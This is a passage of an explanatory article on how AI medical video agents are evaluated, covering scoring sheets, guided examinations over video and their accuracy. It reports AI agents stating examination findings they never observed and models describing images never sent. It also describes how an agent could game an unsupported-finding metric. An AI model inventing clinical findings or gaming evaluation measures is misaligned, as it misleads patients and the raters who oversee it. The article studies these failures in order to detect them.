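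| Observes correctly where Maria points | Ask where it hurts, and read that the pain is in the upper middle of the abdomen | No, although it would learn the same fact |
| Assesses visible discomfort | Ask how bad the pain is | No, but an evaluator might give half |
| Checks for fatigue and pallor | Ask whether she has been tired or looked pale | Arguably yes, since asking is a way of checking |
| Notes the absence of severe distress or alarming symptoms | Establish that the pain is moderate and that she has no alarming symptoms | Yes, as the item is worded |

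The last two points would give it 50% without any video. A clinician who sees nothing could therefore score 18 out of 20 in this case, rather than the 16 counted earlier.

The rating for use of live video is stranger. AMIE (Text) should have received either a 1 or "not applicable", but it scored 30%. Nagda and colleagues converted the scale of 1 to 5 to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so 30% corresponds to an average of 2.2, a little above "poor". Evaluators who rated it must have given some credit for something other than video, perhaps for drawing out symptoms that a doctor would normally see.

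The third row is easier to explain because a system can type instructions for an examination and ask the patient to type back what happened. AMIE (Text) apparently did this more often or better than the physicians did over video. That may be good practice, but the rating doesn't measure the system's visual perception.

Palepu and Schaekermann describe the text system as a baseline that isolates what sound and video contribute. On the perception items, AMIE (Video) scored 74% and the text system scored 41%, so that contribution is 33 percentage points. The 74% alone would exaggerate how much AMIE (Video) perceived, because much of the information was available from words. If 41% is the most a system could score from words alone, sound and video added 33 of the remaining 59 points, or 56%.

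AMIE (Video) scored 83% on the full scoring sheets and AMIE (Text) scored 75%. If perception accounts for a fifth of the points in most cases, as it does in Maria's, the 33-point gap on perception contributes about 6.6 points of that 8-point difference. The two systems did not differ significantly on the other four parts of the scoring sheet.

The main study had no group of physicians who couldn't see the patient, so it doesn't show how much seeing helped them. The six-point gap between the physicians' 47% and AMIE (Text)'s 41% doesn't measure this, because physicians who couldn't see might have scored much lower than AMIE (Text) did.

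### The six-arm pilot

In a smaller pilot before the main study, Nagda and colleagues ran 20 other cases with both AMIE and physicians consulting by text, by audio alone and by video with sound. The same actor played a case in all six versions, but a different physician took each of the three physician consultations, so that none could use what they had learned from an earlier one. An auto-rater scored the results from the transcripts and the post-call questionnaires.

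| | Text | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE: perception and examination | 42.5% | 52.1% | 70.4% |
| PCPs: perception and examination | 26.2% | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| AMIE: whole scoring sheet | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| PCPs: whole scoring sheet | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |

Comparing audio with video isolates the camera's effect. The camera helped both AMIE and the physicians about equally, raising AMIE's perception score by 18.3 points and the physicians' by 17.1. AMIE led by 14.2 points with audio alone and by 15.4 with video. On these figures, almost all of its lead on "perception" came from something other than seeing the patient better. It may have asked more questions about physical signs or written them down more fully.

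This is the best available evidence on where AMIE's lead comes from, but it is weak. With only 20 cases, the margins of error are wide (the 95% interval for the physicians' video score is 38.8% to 71.2%). Differences between the three physicians on a case also affect the comparison. The physicians' whole-sheet score rose by 11 points from text to audio, mostly because they took better histories, which suggests that typing held them back.

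The auto-rater was also limited because it never saw the recordings. It could not credit clinicians for signs they noticed but neither mentioned nor wrote down, and it could not check that a reported sign was really on screen. The questionnaire asks for "any audio-visual cues you noticed", so thorough writers have an advantage over terse ones. The evaluators in the main study could watch the video, but they read the same questionnaire.

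Repeating the main study with an audio-only group for both AMIE and the physicians would settle much of this. Case writers could also reword the items, for example by changing "checks for pallor" to "describes the patient's colour as it appears on the video, or says that the lighting is too poor to judge". A text-only system would then score close to zero, and any points it still earned would show which items need more work.

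### Hearing distress and acting on it

An agent may detect a sign correctly but not act on it. In the single-turn tests, Nagda and colleagues saw AMIE detect poor sound without asking the patient to fix it. This may partly explain why the score for environment and set-up was only 46%, although bad lighting is easy to see.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this gap in four commercial voice systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher who calls back after a 911 call drops. The caller says it was an accident and everything is fine. The caller is calm in one version and crying in the other, but the opening words are identical. A dispatcher who hears crying should arrange for someone to check that the caller is safe.

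All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, as they did with the calm one. In a separate test, the researchers played the opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed. Three of the systems could usually tell the difference. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, for instance, answered yes in all 20 runs with the crying voice and none with the calm one. A language model given only the written words never answered yes, so the systems must have got the answer from the sound.

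The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, shows why a test of noticing needs examples without the sign. In a scenario about a bank transfer, it labelled both the frightened voice and the calm voice as frightened in 20 out of 20 runs each, so its perfect score on the frightened voice is not evidence that it can detect fear. Similarly, a high score on AMIE's clips of people in pain would be more convincing alongside a low rate of "pain" answers for matching clips of people who are comfortable.

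Bartelds and colleagues then told the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to end the call based on words alone if the caller sounded distressed. The systems mentioned the distress more often, but they still ended the call in 19 of 20 runs. A scoring sheet that gave a point for acknowledging distress would have shown an improvement. The same kind of instruction worked better for the bank transfer, where the systems referred the frightened customer to staff in 15 of 20 runs.

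These results may not carry over to AMIE, which has a separate Perception agent and a Planner. The voices were synthetic, each condition had only five runs, and the dispatcher's instructions described the call as "short" and "routine", which may have encouraged the systems to end it. But the gap also appeared in a broader test. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) kept the words of 183 scenarios fixed and changed the voice or background sound so that the correct action also changed. In one scenario, a medical monitor beeps in the background. A system passes only if changing the audio affects its actions more than those of a system that reads only the words. Of the 23 systems tested, 11 passed.

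In Mangla's test, most of the leading systems' errors involved sounds they had detected. They failed to respond to resignation or confusion far more often than to acute alarm. In a medical consultation, such a system would respond to a patient who is gasping but accept "I'm all right" from one who sounds hopeless.

Researchers could test medical video agents in the same way. An actor could play Maria twice with the same words, once sitting comfortably and once doubled over and struggling to finish a sentence. Maria needs routine treatment in the first case and urgent assessment in the second. Evaluators could check separately whether the Perception agent's list of observations and the advice differed between the two consultations. If the list includes the distress but the advice stays the same, a faster or sharper camera won't fix the problem.

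## Scoring a physical examination guided over video

An agent can notice that a patient is struggling for breath just by paying attention, but to check for an inflamed gallbladder it has to get the patient to do something, and a lot can go wrong before there is anything to see. Shah and colleagues reviewed 20 recordings of AI co-clinician and traced its examination failures to four successive steps: choosing a manoeuvre, instructing the patient, adapting to what the patient does, and interpreting the result. They give examples of each kind of failure but no counts.

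### From choosing a manoeuvre to interpreting it

A rater can see from the recording which manoeuvres the agent chose. In a case of gallbladder disease, AI co-clinician had the patient press under the ribs on the right side while breathing in. In person, a doctor does the pressing and records a positive Murphy's sign if pain makes the patient stop mid-breath. The actor playing the patient did stop. The more common problem was that the agent left out manoeuvres that would have worked over video. To mark an omission, a rater needs a list of what the clinician should have done, and such a list can be unfair to a clinician who picks a different but reasonable test. Shah and colleagues wanted their scoring sheets to allow for several clinical styles, but the sheet for Chris, the construction worker with the torn shoulder muscle, lists no alternative to the empty-can test.

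The transcript is usually enough to judge the agent's instructions. Myasthenia gravis can weaken the muscles that move the eyes, so a doctor typically asks the patient to track a moving finger. AI co-clinician correctly chose this examination but told the patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger to show. It could have told the patient to look up, then left, then right. Shah and colleagues describe a myasthenia consultation in which it did guide the patient's eyes in one direction at a time, over several turns, until the double vision got worse.

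The physicians also couldn't point or demonstrate, because the actors couldn't see them. In the sample dialogue for Chris's case, the doctor shows him how to hold his arm ("Like this"), which no clinician in the study could do. But the actors were residents, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they probably carried out the manoeuvres with great precision. A resident told to press on the right upper abdomen knows where to press and why, so a vague instruction could still produce a good examination.

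To score adaptation, a rater has to compare what the agent requested with what the patient did. The 30-second arm hold in myasthenia is a success at this step, but it was needed because the first instruction had not produced a long enough hold. A single score for the whole manoeuvre could give full marks and hide the short first hold. AMIE failed at the same step when a patient in its video study moved the left knee instead of the right. It did not detect the error, so anything it concluded from the movement was about the wrong knee. A rater who doesn't watch the video could easily miss this, because the transcript might show only a request to bend the right knee and the patient saying "okay".

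Interpretation is the hardest step to score because an agent can state the right finding without having seen it. The inhaler case is some of the better evidence that AI co-clinician was watching. The agent asked an actor playing a patient with asthma to demonstrate the inhaler, and it identified three mistakes. The actor didn't shake the canister, held it several inches from the mouth, and breathed in at the wrong moment. An agent might guess one of these, but it would be unlikely to name all three without watching. The agent then coached the actor through the correct sequence, and Shah and colleagues report immediate relief of symptoms. Because the actor had no asthma, the relief shows only that the actor responded to the coaching. At its worst, the agent reported findings that it had never elicited.

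A total score can't show which steps an agent gets wrong. An agent that gets each of the four steps right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right in 0.85⁴, or 52%, of manoeuvres. An agent that chooses only 52% of the necessary manoeuvres but performs those perfectly would get the same total score. Better instructions would help only the first agent.

### The rotator cuff sheet, item by item

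Every examination item is scored from 0 to 2. A clinician gets a 0 for doing no examination or one that only works in person, a 1 for observing some features but missing important findings, and a 2 for adapting the examination well to video and reporting it clearly. Telling the patient to "follow my finger" therefore earns a 0, the same as not examining the eyes. It's unclear how to score a clinician who words an instruction badly but describes the resulting movement accurately.

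Chris's sheet has five examination items.

| Item | What the actor should show | Feasible with the patient alone at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the patient through the empty-can test | Pain and weakness | Yes, using a water bottle or the other arm as resistance, though strength is hard to judge |
| Have the patient check the back for tenderness | No pain | Partly, since he can't reach all of his upper back |
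| Have the patient press on the shoulder joint | Pain | Yes, if the clinician explains where to press |
| Assess active range of motion, in which he moves the arm himself | Pain when raising the arm to the side | Yes |
| Assess passive range of motion, in which someone else moves the arm | Full movement | Only with a helper or a workaround |

The empty-can test is the most important item because the case notes call it the key finding leading to the diagnosis, but it earns no more credit than checking the back. Both items are also harder to assess over video than they seem. Nagda and colleagues rate strength testing as less feasible over video than watching a patient move, and they list the back among the parts of the body that a video call can't properly examine. Chris can reach over his shoulder with his good arm and press on some of the sore area, which is probably enough to tell him whether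 pressing there hurts.

Passive range of motion is the awkward item to score because Chris is alone, so nobody can move his arm while he relaxes it. A clinician who skips the test or attempts it as if in a clinic gets a 0. As the item is worded, a clinician who correctly says that this part needs an in-person visit would also get a 0, because they still have not assessed it.

To test passive movement over video, patients can lift the bad arm with the good one or use a stick. *Video-based examination of patients with shoulder pain* (Pålsson, Ljung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 articles and found one that used each method. When patients used the good arm, in the study by Rabin and colleagues (2020), passive movement appeared more restricted over video than in person. The clinician also can't tell whether the bad arm is relaxed or helping. That matters for Chris because the diagnosis depends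 partly on the difference between active and passive movement.

The published sheet leaves the points for passive movement blank and gives two points to each of the other four items. The maximum for examination is therefore 10 if passive movement counts and 8 if it doesn't. A physician who earned full points on the other four items but none for passive movement would score 80% in the first case and 100% in the second.

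The doctor in the sample dialogue scores much lower, with 2 points out of 8 or 10. After a few questions, this doctor guides Chris through the empty-can test, sees him struggle and diagnoses a rotator cuff injury. The case writers evidently thought one well-chosen test could be enough for the diagnosis, but the sheet gives more points for a fuller examination.

Splitting the empty-can item into the four steps would make its score more informative. A clinician could earn half a point each for choosing a suitable test, explaining the arm position and resistance, correcting or confirming what Chris does, and reporting a result that matches the recording. The passive item could give full credit for using the other arm and calling the result approximate, or for explaining why the test has to wait.

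### Who examined more

Averaged over all the cases, the examination scores in the co-clinician study were far apart.

| | Examination score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 73% | 65–81% |
| AI co-clinician | 51% | 41–62% |
| GPT-Realtime | 18% | 10–26% |
| AI co-clinician without its Planner | 9% | 5–13% |

Examination scored lowest of the seven domains in every arm, including the physicians'. This suggests that guiding an examination by voice is difficult for anyone, that the sheets require more than clinicians usually do, or both.

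Removing the Planner (last row) lowered AI co-clinician's score by 42 points, although the Talker still received the same live video. The Planner tracks what remains to be done, so the agent probably lost most of those points because it never started an examination or didn't persist with it, rather than because it couldn't see. The actors' comments support this explanation. They said that without the Planner, consultations were quicker and the agent was more inclined to leave the work to in-person doctors. GPT-Realtime, which had to request still frames, scored at least as well as this version, so continuous video was not enough for a good score.

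Shah and colleagues report that AI co-clinician fell furthest behind physicians on examination in cases including unstable angina, in which reduced blood flow to the heart causes chest pain. They also report that the agent routinely ended this consultation early and insisted that the patient go to an emergency room, and they fault it for not naming the tests needed there. But someone who may be about to have a heart attack gains little from a longer examination over video, so some of the lost points may reflect a reasonable decision to stop.

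In the AMIE video study, the closest measure of a guided examination is the rating for partnering with the patient on an examination. On its five-point scale, AMIE (Video) scored just below "good" (72%), AMIE (Text) scored "fair" (51%), and the physicians scored between "poor" and "fair" (39%).

Under the guidance for this item, evaluators consider whether the doctor asked the patient to perform manoeuvres or use a home device such as a blood pressure cuff, followed by verbal confirmation of the findings. A text system can do all of this, and so can a video agent that fails to correct a patient who bends the wrong knee and only asks whether it hurt. The rating therefore mostly measures the first two steps, choosing and instructing, and much less whether the agent adapted to the patient or interpreted the movement correctly.

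Nagda and colleagues say the physicians were rated low because they often relied on questions instead of asking patients to move. They suggest this habit came from ordinary practice, where physicians examine patients in the clinic. A patient actor they interviewed also found AMIE more proactive about examining. Even with the extra examining, AMIE's consultations averaged 8.9 minutes, compared with 9.3 for the physicians.

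### Whether the manoeuvres work over video

A high score on the empty-can item shows that an agent ran the test well, but not that the test gives the right answer over video. Checking that requires examining real patients both over video and in person, because actors produce whatever finding the script specifies.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Telemedicine-Based Shoulder Examination Compared With MRI* (Beraldo, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) compared in-person and video versions of the empty-can test, which it calls the Jobe test. Thirty-two patients with shoulder pain had both examinations on the same day, with different examiners. In person, a surgeon pushed down on the patient's arm, and over video, patients pushed against it with their other arm. The results matched for all 32 patients on whether the test hurt, but for only 25 on whether the arm was weak.

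Agreement of 25 out of 32, or 78%, sounds respectable, but almost everyone in the study had a weak arm, so two examiners could agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The video examiner found weakness in 29 patients (90.6%) and the in-person examiners in 26 (81.3%). If their judgements had been unrelated, both would have found weakness in 0.906 × 0.813, or 73.6%, of patients, and both would have found normal strength in 0.094 × 0.188, or 1.8%. They would therefore have agreed by chance in 75.4% of patients. They actually agreed in 78.1%, so κ = (0.781 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

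| Test | Agreement on pain | κ | Agreement on weakness | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-can (supraspinatus) | 100% | 1.00 | 78% | 0.11 |
| Turning the forearm outwards against resistance (infraspinatus) | 84% | 0.37 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Bear hug (subscapularis) | 88% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.47 |

The perfect κ for pain depends on a single patient. Both examinations found pain in 31 patients and none in the remaining one. If just one examiner had recorded pain in that patient too, agreement would have fallen only to 97%, but κ would have dropped from 1 to 0. Because the sample included so few healthy shoulders, neither κ value should carry much weight.

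In all three tests, the video examiner found weakness more often than the surgeons did in person. On the empty-can test, the video examiner recorded weakness in all six patients whose MRI showed a supraspinatus that was inflamed or worn but not fully torn. An agent could therefore run the test perfectly, describe it accurately and still report weakness too often. Different examiners did the video and in-person examinations, which would explain some of the disagreement but probably not all of it. In a related study by the same group, summarised by Pålsson and colleagues, κ ranged from 0.63 to 1 for in-person examinations and from 0.11 to 1 when video was involved.

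Other studies found a similar pattern, although their figures vary. In a Canadian study of 30 patients by Sheth and colleagues (2025), also in Pålsson's review, κ was 0.57 for the empty-can test and 0.65 for the painful arc, in which the patient raises the arm sideways and reports where it hurts. Agreement on how far patients could move the shoulder was good. Across the studies in the review that reported individual tests, tests that rely on pain or movement showed better agreement than tests that rely on strength. This evidence suggests that active range of motion is among the most trustworthy items on Chris's sheet and that the weakness in his empty-can test is among the least trustworthy.

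Agreement on the final diagnosis varied even more. Rabin and colleagues found that video and in-person examiners reached the same diagnosis in 85% of 47 patients. Another study in the review, of only 14 shoulder patients, found the same diagnosis in 29% and a similar one in another 50%.

Beyond the shoulder, the evidence is patchy. *A scoping review of the unassisted physical exam* (Yao, Adam and colleagues, 2022) found 74 studies of examinations carried out over video without a trained helper or special equipment. Sixty-one compared them with examinations in person, and 54 of those reported that the two were equivalent. But the median study had 27 participants, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. Neurology accounted for 38 of the 74, but many of these tested memory and thinking, so they give little evidence about whether a camera can show an arm drifting downwards.

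Yao and colleagues found only one study of the abdomen, a report of a single patient with suspected appendicitis, so there is very little support for a self-administered Murphy's sign. A more recent study of children in rural Catalonia, *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model*, found lower accuracy for abdominal problems than for ears, throats and skin, even with professionals at both ends of the call.

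Both AI teams cite work on adapting examinations to video, but much of it doesn't test whether video examinations give correct results. *The virtual physical exam in the 21st century* (2019) notes that data on validity were limited. For *Translatability of physical examination to teleconsultation in primary care settings*, Tong, Waheed and colleagues analysed examinations from general practitioners' in-person consultations rather than examining the same patients in person and over video.

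The shoulder figures may also overstate how well an AI agent would do. Beraldo's patients watched an instructional video beforehand on positioning, camera set-up and the manoeuvres, and the examiner corrected them during the call. Several guides in Pålsson's review recommend that the patient stand 1.5 to 1.8 metres from the camera. An agent talking to someone seated at a laptop has to arrange all this itself. In all these comparisons, a human examiner watched the screen. To know how far to trust an AI's reading of an empty-can test, researchers would have to repeat Beraldo's study with the AI conducting the video examination.

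### Better care or more activity

Nagda and colleagues see AMIE's readiness to examine patients as a potential advantage, since an AI has less reason to hurry and may gather information that a physician would leave for a later visit. They also call for further research on whether the extra manoeuvres are necessary and what they add to the diagnosis, since they take the patient time and effort.

One reason for scepticism is that AMIE (Video) and AMIE (Text) scored almost the same on diagnosis, 91% and 90%, even though evaluators rated the video version's examinations much higher. Nagda and colleagues connect this with outpatient studies by Hampton and colleagues (1975) and Peterson and colleagues (1992), in which doctors could usually make the diagnosis from the history. *Telehealth Clinical Appropriateness and Quality* questions whether the traditional examination should be the standard for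 telehealth at all, since the evidence for its accuracy is disputed.

Extra tests can also do harm by producing false alarms. If each of five manoeuvres wrongly suggests disease in 10% of healthy people, and the errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one false alarm. Real manoeuvres often overlap, so the true figure might be lower, but a score that only rises with more examination does not reflect this risk.

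AMIE (Text) also examined patients, through typed instructions, so the near-tie in diagnosis compares examining with a camera to examining without one. This makes it weaker evidence against examining itself. Nagda and colleagues add that the text system was already close to the ceiling on these cases, so video had little room to improve on it. The physicians examined least and put the correct diagnosis first in 77% of cases, but they differed from AMIE in too many other ways for us to attribute their lower accuracy to the missing examinations.

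An examination can guide treatment as well as diagnosis. The patient with the inhaler may already know that they have asthma. Watching them use it shows why the treatment isn't working, and correcting their technique could help more than a new prescription. Top-1 diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that effects on patient care may matter more than agreement with an in-person examination, and that a video examination should aim to give the clinician information they can act on.

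The strongest argument for video is that it can show when a patient's words conflict with visible signs, as when a patient names one medicine while holding up another. Wider telehealth research gives this some support. Nagda and colleagues cite a review that found telephone and video consultations about equally effective, but also work in which adding video reduced medication errors and improved diagnosis.

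Chris's case contains a milder conflict. He denies any weakness in his arms when asked, but then can't lift the water bottle properly, so an agent that relied on his answer would be misled. A text system could also have him try the bottle and type what happened, and he would probably report the struggle. The test exposes the conflict, and the camera is needed only if Chris does the test wrongly or doesn't notice the result. The patient who moved the wrong knee is a better example of the need for video, because they may well have typed that the movement was fine.

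Researchers could separate the value of examining patients from the value of seeing them by testing a third version of AMIE that has live video but may not ask for any manoeuvre. If this version matched the full system on diagnosis, treatment and referral, the manoeuvres would seem to add little, at least in those cases. Some of the cases would need to have a history and an examination that suggest different diagnoses. For the same reason, case writers could note beside each examination item what the clinician should do differently if the result is positive. Items without a note could be removed from the scoring sheet, while Chris's empty-can test would keep its points because it changes the diagnosis from a back problem to a shoulder injury.

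## Findings reported but never observed

In some of the co-clinician study's recordings, AI co-clinician confidently described examination findings that it could not have obtained from the call. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", meaning that the agent infers a finding from how such cases usually unfold. It reported specific findings from auscultation (listening to the body, usually through a stethoscope), which isn't possible over an ordinary video call. In the pancreatitis case, it inferred rebound tenderness (pain when the pressing hand lets go) without asking the patient anything further. Rebound tenderness suggests that the lining of the abdomen is inflamed, so inventing it could change how urgently a patient seeks care.

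Contextual completion differs from misreading a gesture in that the agent may report a finding when there was nothing on the screen to misread. The two errors can be hard to tell apart. When the agent misread where the pancreatitis patient was pointing, it placed the pain where pancreatitis typically causes it. Expecting a typical case could explain both errors, although Shah and colleagues don't make that connection.

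They describe contextual completion as a new safety risk specific to telemedicine, but similar errors occur without video. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* covers a webinar held by Avant, a medical defence organisation. One doctor described an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from the conversation in a consultation, recording a neurological examination that never took place. Such anecdotes can't show how common the error is.

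### Why a model might report what it expects

Shah and colleagues attribute contextual completion to next-token prediction, the objective that trains a language model to continue a text with whatever is likely to come next. Written cases with a history of severe upper abdominal pain and vomiting often go on to describe a tender abdomen. A model that has learned this pattern might mention tenderness even if no one pressed on the abdomen.

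This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Reviewers found the error by watching recordings, and nobody varied how strongly the patient's history pointed to a finding. The agent could also have misheard the patient, for example, or mistaken an unrelated grimace for a reaction to being pressed.

To test this directly, researchers could show the agent the same clip of a patient pressing on the abdomen with a neutral face, once after a history that suggests pancreatitis and once after a history that suggests a pulled muscle. If the agent reported tenderness more often after the first history, the history would be affecting its reports. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a similar experiment on still images, in which three leading models received no image and invented diagnoses that depended on the demographic details in the text.

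### When an invented finding earns points

Suppose Chris, whose shoulder muscle is torn, does the empty-can test with his arm off camera, and the agent says it can see that the arm is weak. The statement happens to be true because weakness is in the script, and the resident playing Chris is feigning it, so he has little reason to object. The agent could well get both points for the item because it chose the right test, explained it and stated a clear finding. The invented finding also supports the correct diagnosis, which earns more points.

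The co-clinician study's score definitions don't explicitly deduct points for inventing a finding. A strict rater could refuse full marks, since a score of 2 requires proper observation, but only if they noticed that the arm was out of view. Similarly, in the AMIE video study's gastritis case, an agent that tells the patient, Maria, that she looks pale might earn the point for checking for pallor, even though the actor can't turn pale.

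Changing the script can expose the error. In a second version, Chris tells exactly the same story but lifts the water bottle easily.

| | Original script: arm is weak | Changed script: arm is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that watches the arm | Reports weakness (correct) | Reports normal strength (correct) |
| Agent that reports what it expects | Reports weakness (correct) | Reports weakness (wrong) |

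Researchers need both versions, because an agent that always reports normal strength would pass the changed one. They could combine the results into a single number:

dependence on the sign = share of calls with weakness reported when the actor shows it − share with weakness reported when the actor doesn't

An agent scores 1 if it always reports correctly and about 0 if its reports don't depend on what the actor shows. If an agent reported weakness in 90% of the original calls and 80% of the changed ones, it would look 90% accurate on the original script but score only 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8) on this measure. The case writers would also have to revise the answer key for the changed calls, since normal strength makes a torn muscle less likely.

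In a third version, Chris could do the test out of frame, and the agent should then ask him to move the camera. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses a comparable design for still images, pairing each question with a relevant picture, an unrelated one or a blank one. When asked which structure a large dark mass on a scan was growing from, the model InternVL3-38B answered "the pituitary gland" for both the unrelated picture and the blank one. The question implied there was a mass, and patients can mislead an agent in the same way by asking about a swelling that isn't visible.

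### Describing images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models describe images they never received. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays and licence plates, but supplied no images. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

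The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Telling a video agent to rely on what it sees may therefore not stop it from inventing findings.

Some of the invented answers were reassuring and others alarming. GPT-5 reported nothing acutely wrong on a non-existent chest X-ray, while Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a non-existent brain scan. In a separate test, the researchers falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. A video agent could make similar errors if the conversation implies that it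 can see the arm clearly when it can't.

A model can also give the right answer without an image. Across six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to use patterns in the questions.

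GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a comparison without video should take into account whether the model is warned. If AMIE (Video) received a blank picture and no warning, it might earn more than the 41% of perception and examination points that AMIE (Text) earned in a text chat, because it would still behave as though it could see. This test would be a stricter check on how much AMIE (Video)'s score depends on the camera.

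Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning up existing tests by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three tests. On one that uses microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The method itself causes some of that drop, because it also removes easy questions and questions that a model guessed correctly. Researchers could do the same for consultations by setting aside the perception items on which an agent earns points with a blank picture.

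The models behind the 60% figure had no picture at all, so it doesn't estimate how often a video agent invents findings. It may also be too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) checked its own two automated judges against people who labelled the answers blind, and both judges overestimated the overall mirage rate. Newer models still make the error. GPT-5.4 was one of the three models that invented diagnoses in the *Hearsay* experiments.

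### What a yes-or-no rating can detect

In the AMIE video study, evaluators judged whether each consultation avoided confabulation (presenting made-up information as fact). Nagda and colleagues found almost no difference between the three groups.

| | Avoided confabulation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Video) | 93% | 88–98% |
| AMIE (Text) | 95% | 91–99% |
| PCPs on video | 93% | 88–98% |

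Reassuringly, evaluators who could watch the recordings did not find AMIE (Video) inventing things in most consultations. They did find a problem in about 7 of every 100, for both AMIE and the physicians. Either the physicians also stated things they had no evidence for, or the evaluators were counting other kinds of false statement. Nagda and colleagues don't give the wording of the question the evaluators answered or describe the consultations that failed.

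Whether contextual completion counts as confabulation could depend on the rater's definition. An earlier AMIE paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), includes instructions for an auto-rater that screened simulated conversations for made-up information. The instructions exempt any "reasonable guess based on information provided by the patient", which might well cover reporting rebound tenderness in someone with the symptoms of pancreatitis. There is no indication that the evaluators in the video study followed this rule.

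Evaluators can also easily miss an invented finding that matches the script. If they caught only half of the affected consultations, the true share would be about 14%.

A yes-or-no judgement also treats one invented finding the same as five, and it penalises clinicians who report more. Suppose AMIE states ten findings per consultation and a physician states four, and each clinician has a fixed, independent chance of inventing each finding. If 93% of consultations in each group contain no invented findings, that chance is 1 − 0.93^(1/10), or 0.7%, for AMIE and 1 − 0.93^(1/4), or 1.8%, for the physician. These counts are hypothetical, but AMIE did examine patients more, so it could have a lower error rate per finding even when the ratings are equal.

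### Labelling the evidence

Shah and colleagues recommend that future evaluations check for unsupported examination findings. Agents would have to distinguish what they observed from what the patient reported and what they inferred. A time-stamped record would mark each manoeuvre, and "evidence tags" would link each conclusion to what the agent saw or heard. In Chris's case, the agent might label the arm's weakness as observed at 4:12, the pain on reaching overhead as patient-reported, and the torn muscle as inferred.

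With these labels, a rater can go straight to 4:12 and check the arm instead of searching the whole recording. AMIE's Perception agent already keeps a running list of observations, so adding times to it seems feasible. But a model generates the list, which could contain an invented sign, so someone still has to check it against the recording.

The results can be summarised as an unsupported-finding rate:

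unsupported-finding rate = unsupported findings ÷ all findings stated

A finding is unsupported if the recording lacks the kind of evidence named in its label. The table applies this rule to a fictional consultation with a man who has abdominal pain.

| Time | Finding the agent states | Agent's label | What the recording contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | The pain began last night | Patient-reported | He says so | Yes |
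| 1:10 | He is pointing just above the navel | Observed | His hand is there | Yes |
| 1:45 | He has vomited twice | Patient-reported | He says so | Yes |
| 2:20 | He winces when he shifts in his chair | Observed | He winces | Yes |
| 3:05 | Pressing on the spot hurts | Patient-reported | He presses and says it hurts | Yes |
| 3:20 | Letting go hurts more | Observed | He lets go slowly and doesn't react | No |
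| 4:00 | His skin isn't yellow | Observed | The room is too dark to tell | No |
| 4:30 | His temperature is 38.1°C | Patient-reported | He reads it from a thermometer | Yes |
| 5:15 | His bowel sounds are quiet | Observed | No bowel sounds are audible on the call | No |
| 5:50 | He is probably dehydrated | Inferred | He has been vomiting and says his mouth is dry | Yes |

Three of the ten findings are unsupported, so the rate is 30%. A yes-or-no rating would show only that the consultation failed. If the agent had said that letting go might hurt more but they hadn't tested it, and had labelled the finding as inferred, the rate would fall to 20%.

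The agent could also lower the rate without becoming more accurate. Repeating ten more things the patient said would bring it to 3 out of 20, or 15%. Researchers should therefore also report the rate for findings labelled as observed, which here is 3 out of 5, or 60%. An agent could avoid that measure too by labelling everything as inferred, so the scoring sheet should give examination points only for observed findings that the recording confirms. An agent that says very little would still have a low rate, so researchers should also report the number of scripted signs it missed.

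Raters should check written answers as well as speech. *Hearsay* describes a "hedged mirage", in which a model acknowledges in its reasoning that the image is missing but fills in the diagnosis field anyway. In the condition where invented diagnoses varied most with the patient's demographics, 66% of the diagnoses invented by Anthropic's Claude were hedged mirages. AMIE could similarly be careful in conversation but still use the post-call questionnaire to record a finding it never observed.

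Part of the checking could be automatic. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because an answer alone can't show whether the model used it. For the invented consultation, researchers could replay the call up to 3:20 with the original sound and a black picture. If the agent still said that letting go hurt more, it probably hadn't relied on the picture. This would show a human rater which findings to check first, but it wouldn't prove that the finding was false, because the history can suggest a sign that is also visible.

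An agent could run the same comparison before it speaks. Asadi and colleagues report that a related heart-imaging system that checks its answers this way reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. In a live consultation, the check would have to fit into the few seconds before the patient expects a reply, or run in the background and correct the agent later.

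## Red-flag screening and escalation

A rater can check an invented examination finding because the agent states it in the recording. If the agent never asks a depressed patient about self-harm, there is no such statement to check, and the call can end pleasantly with the danger undiscovered.

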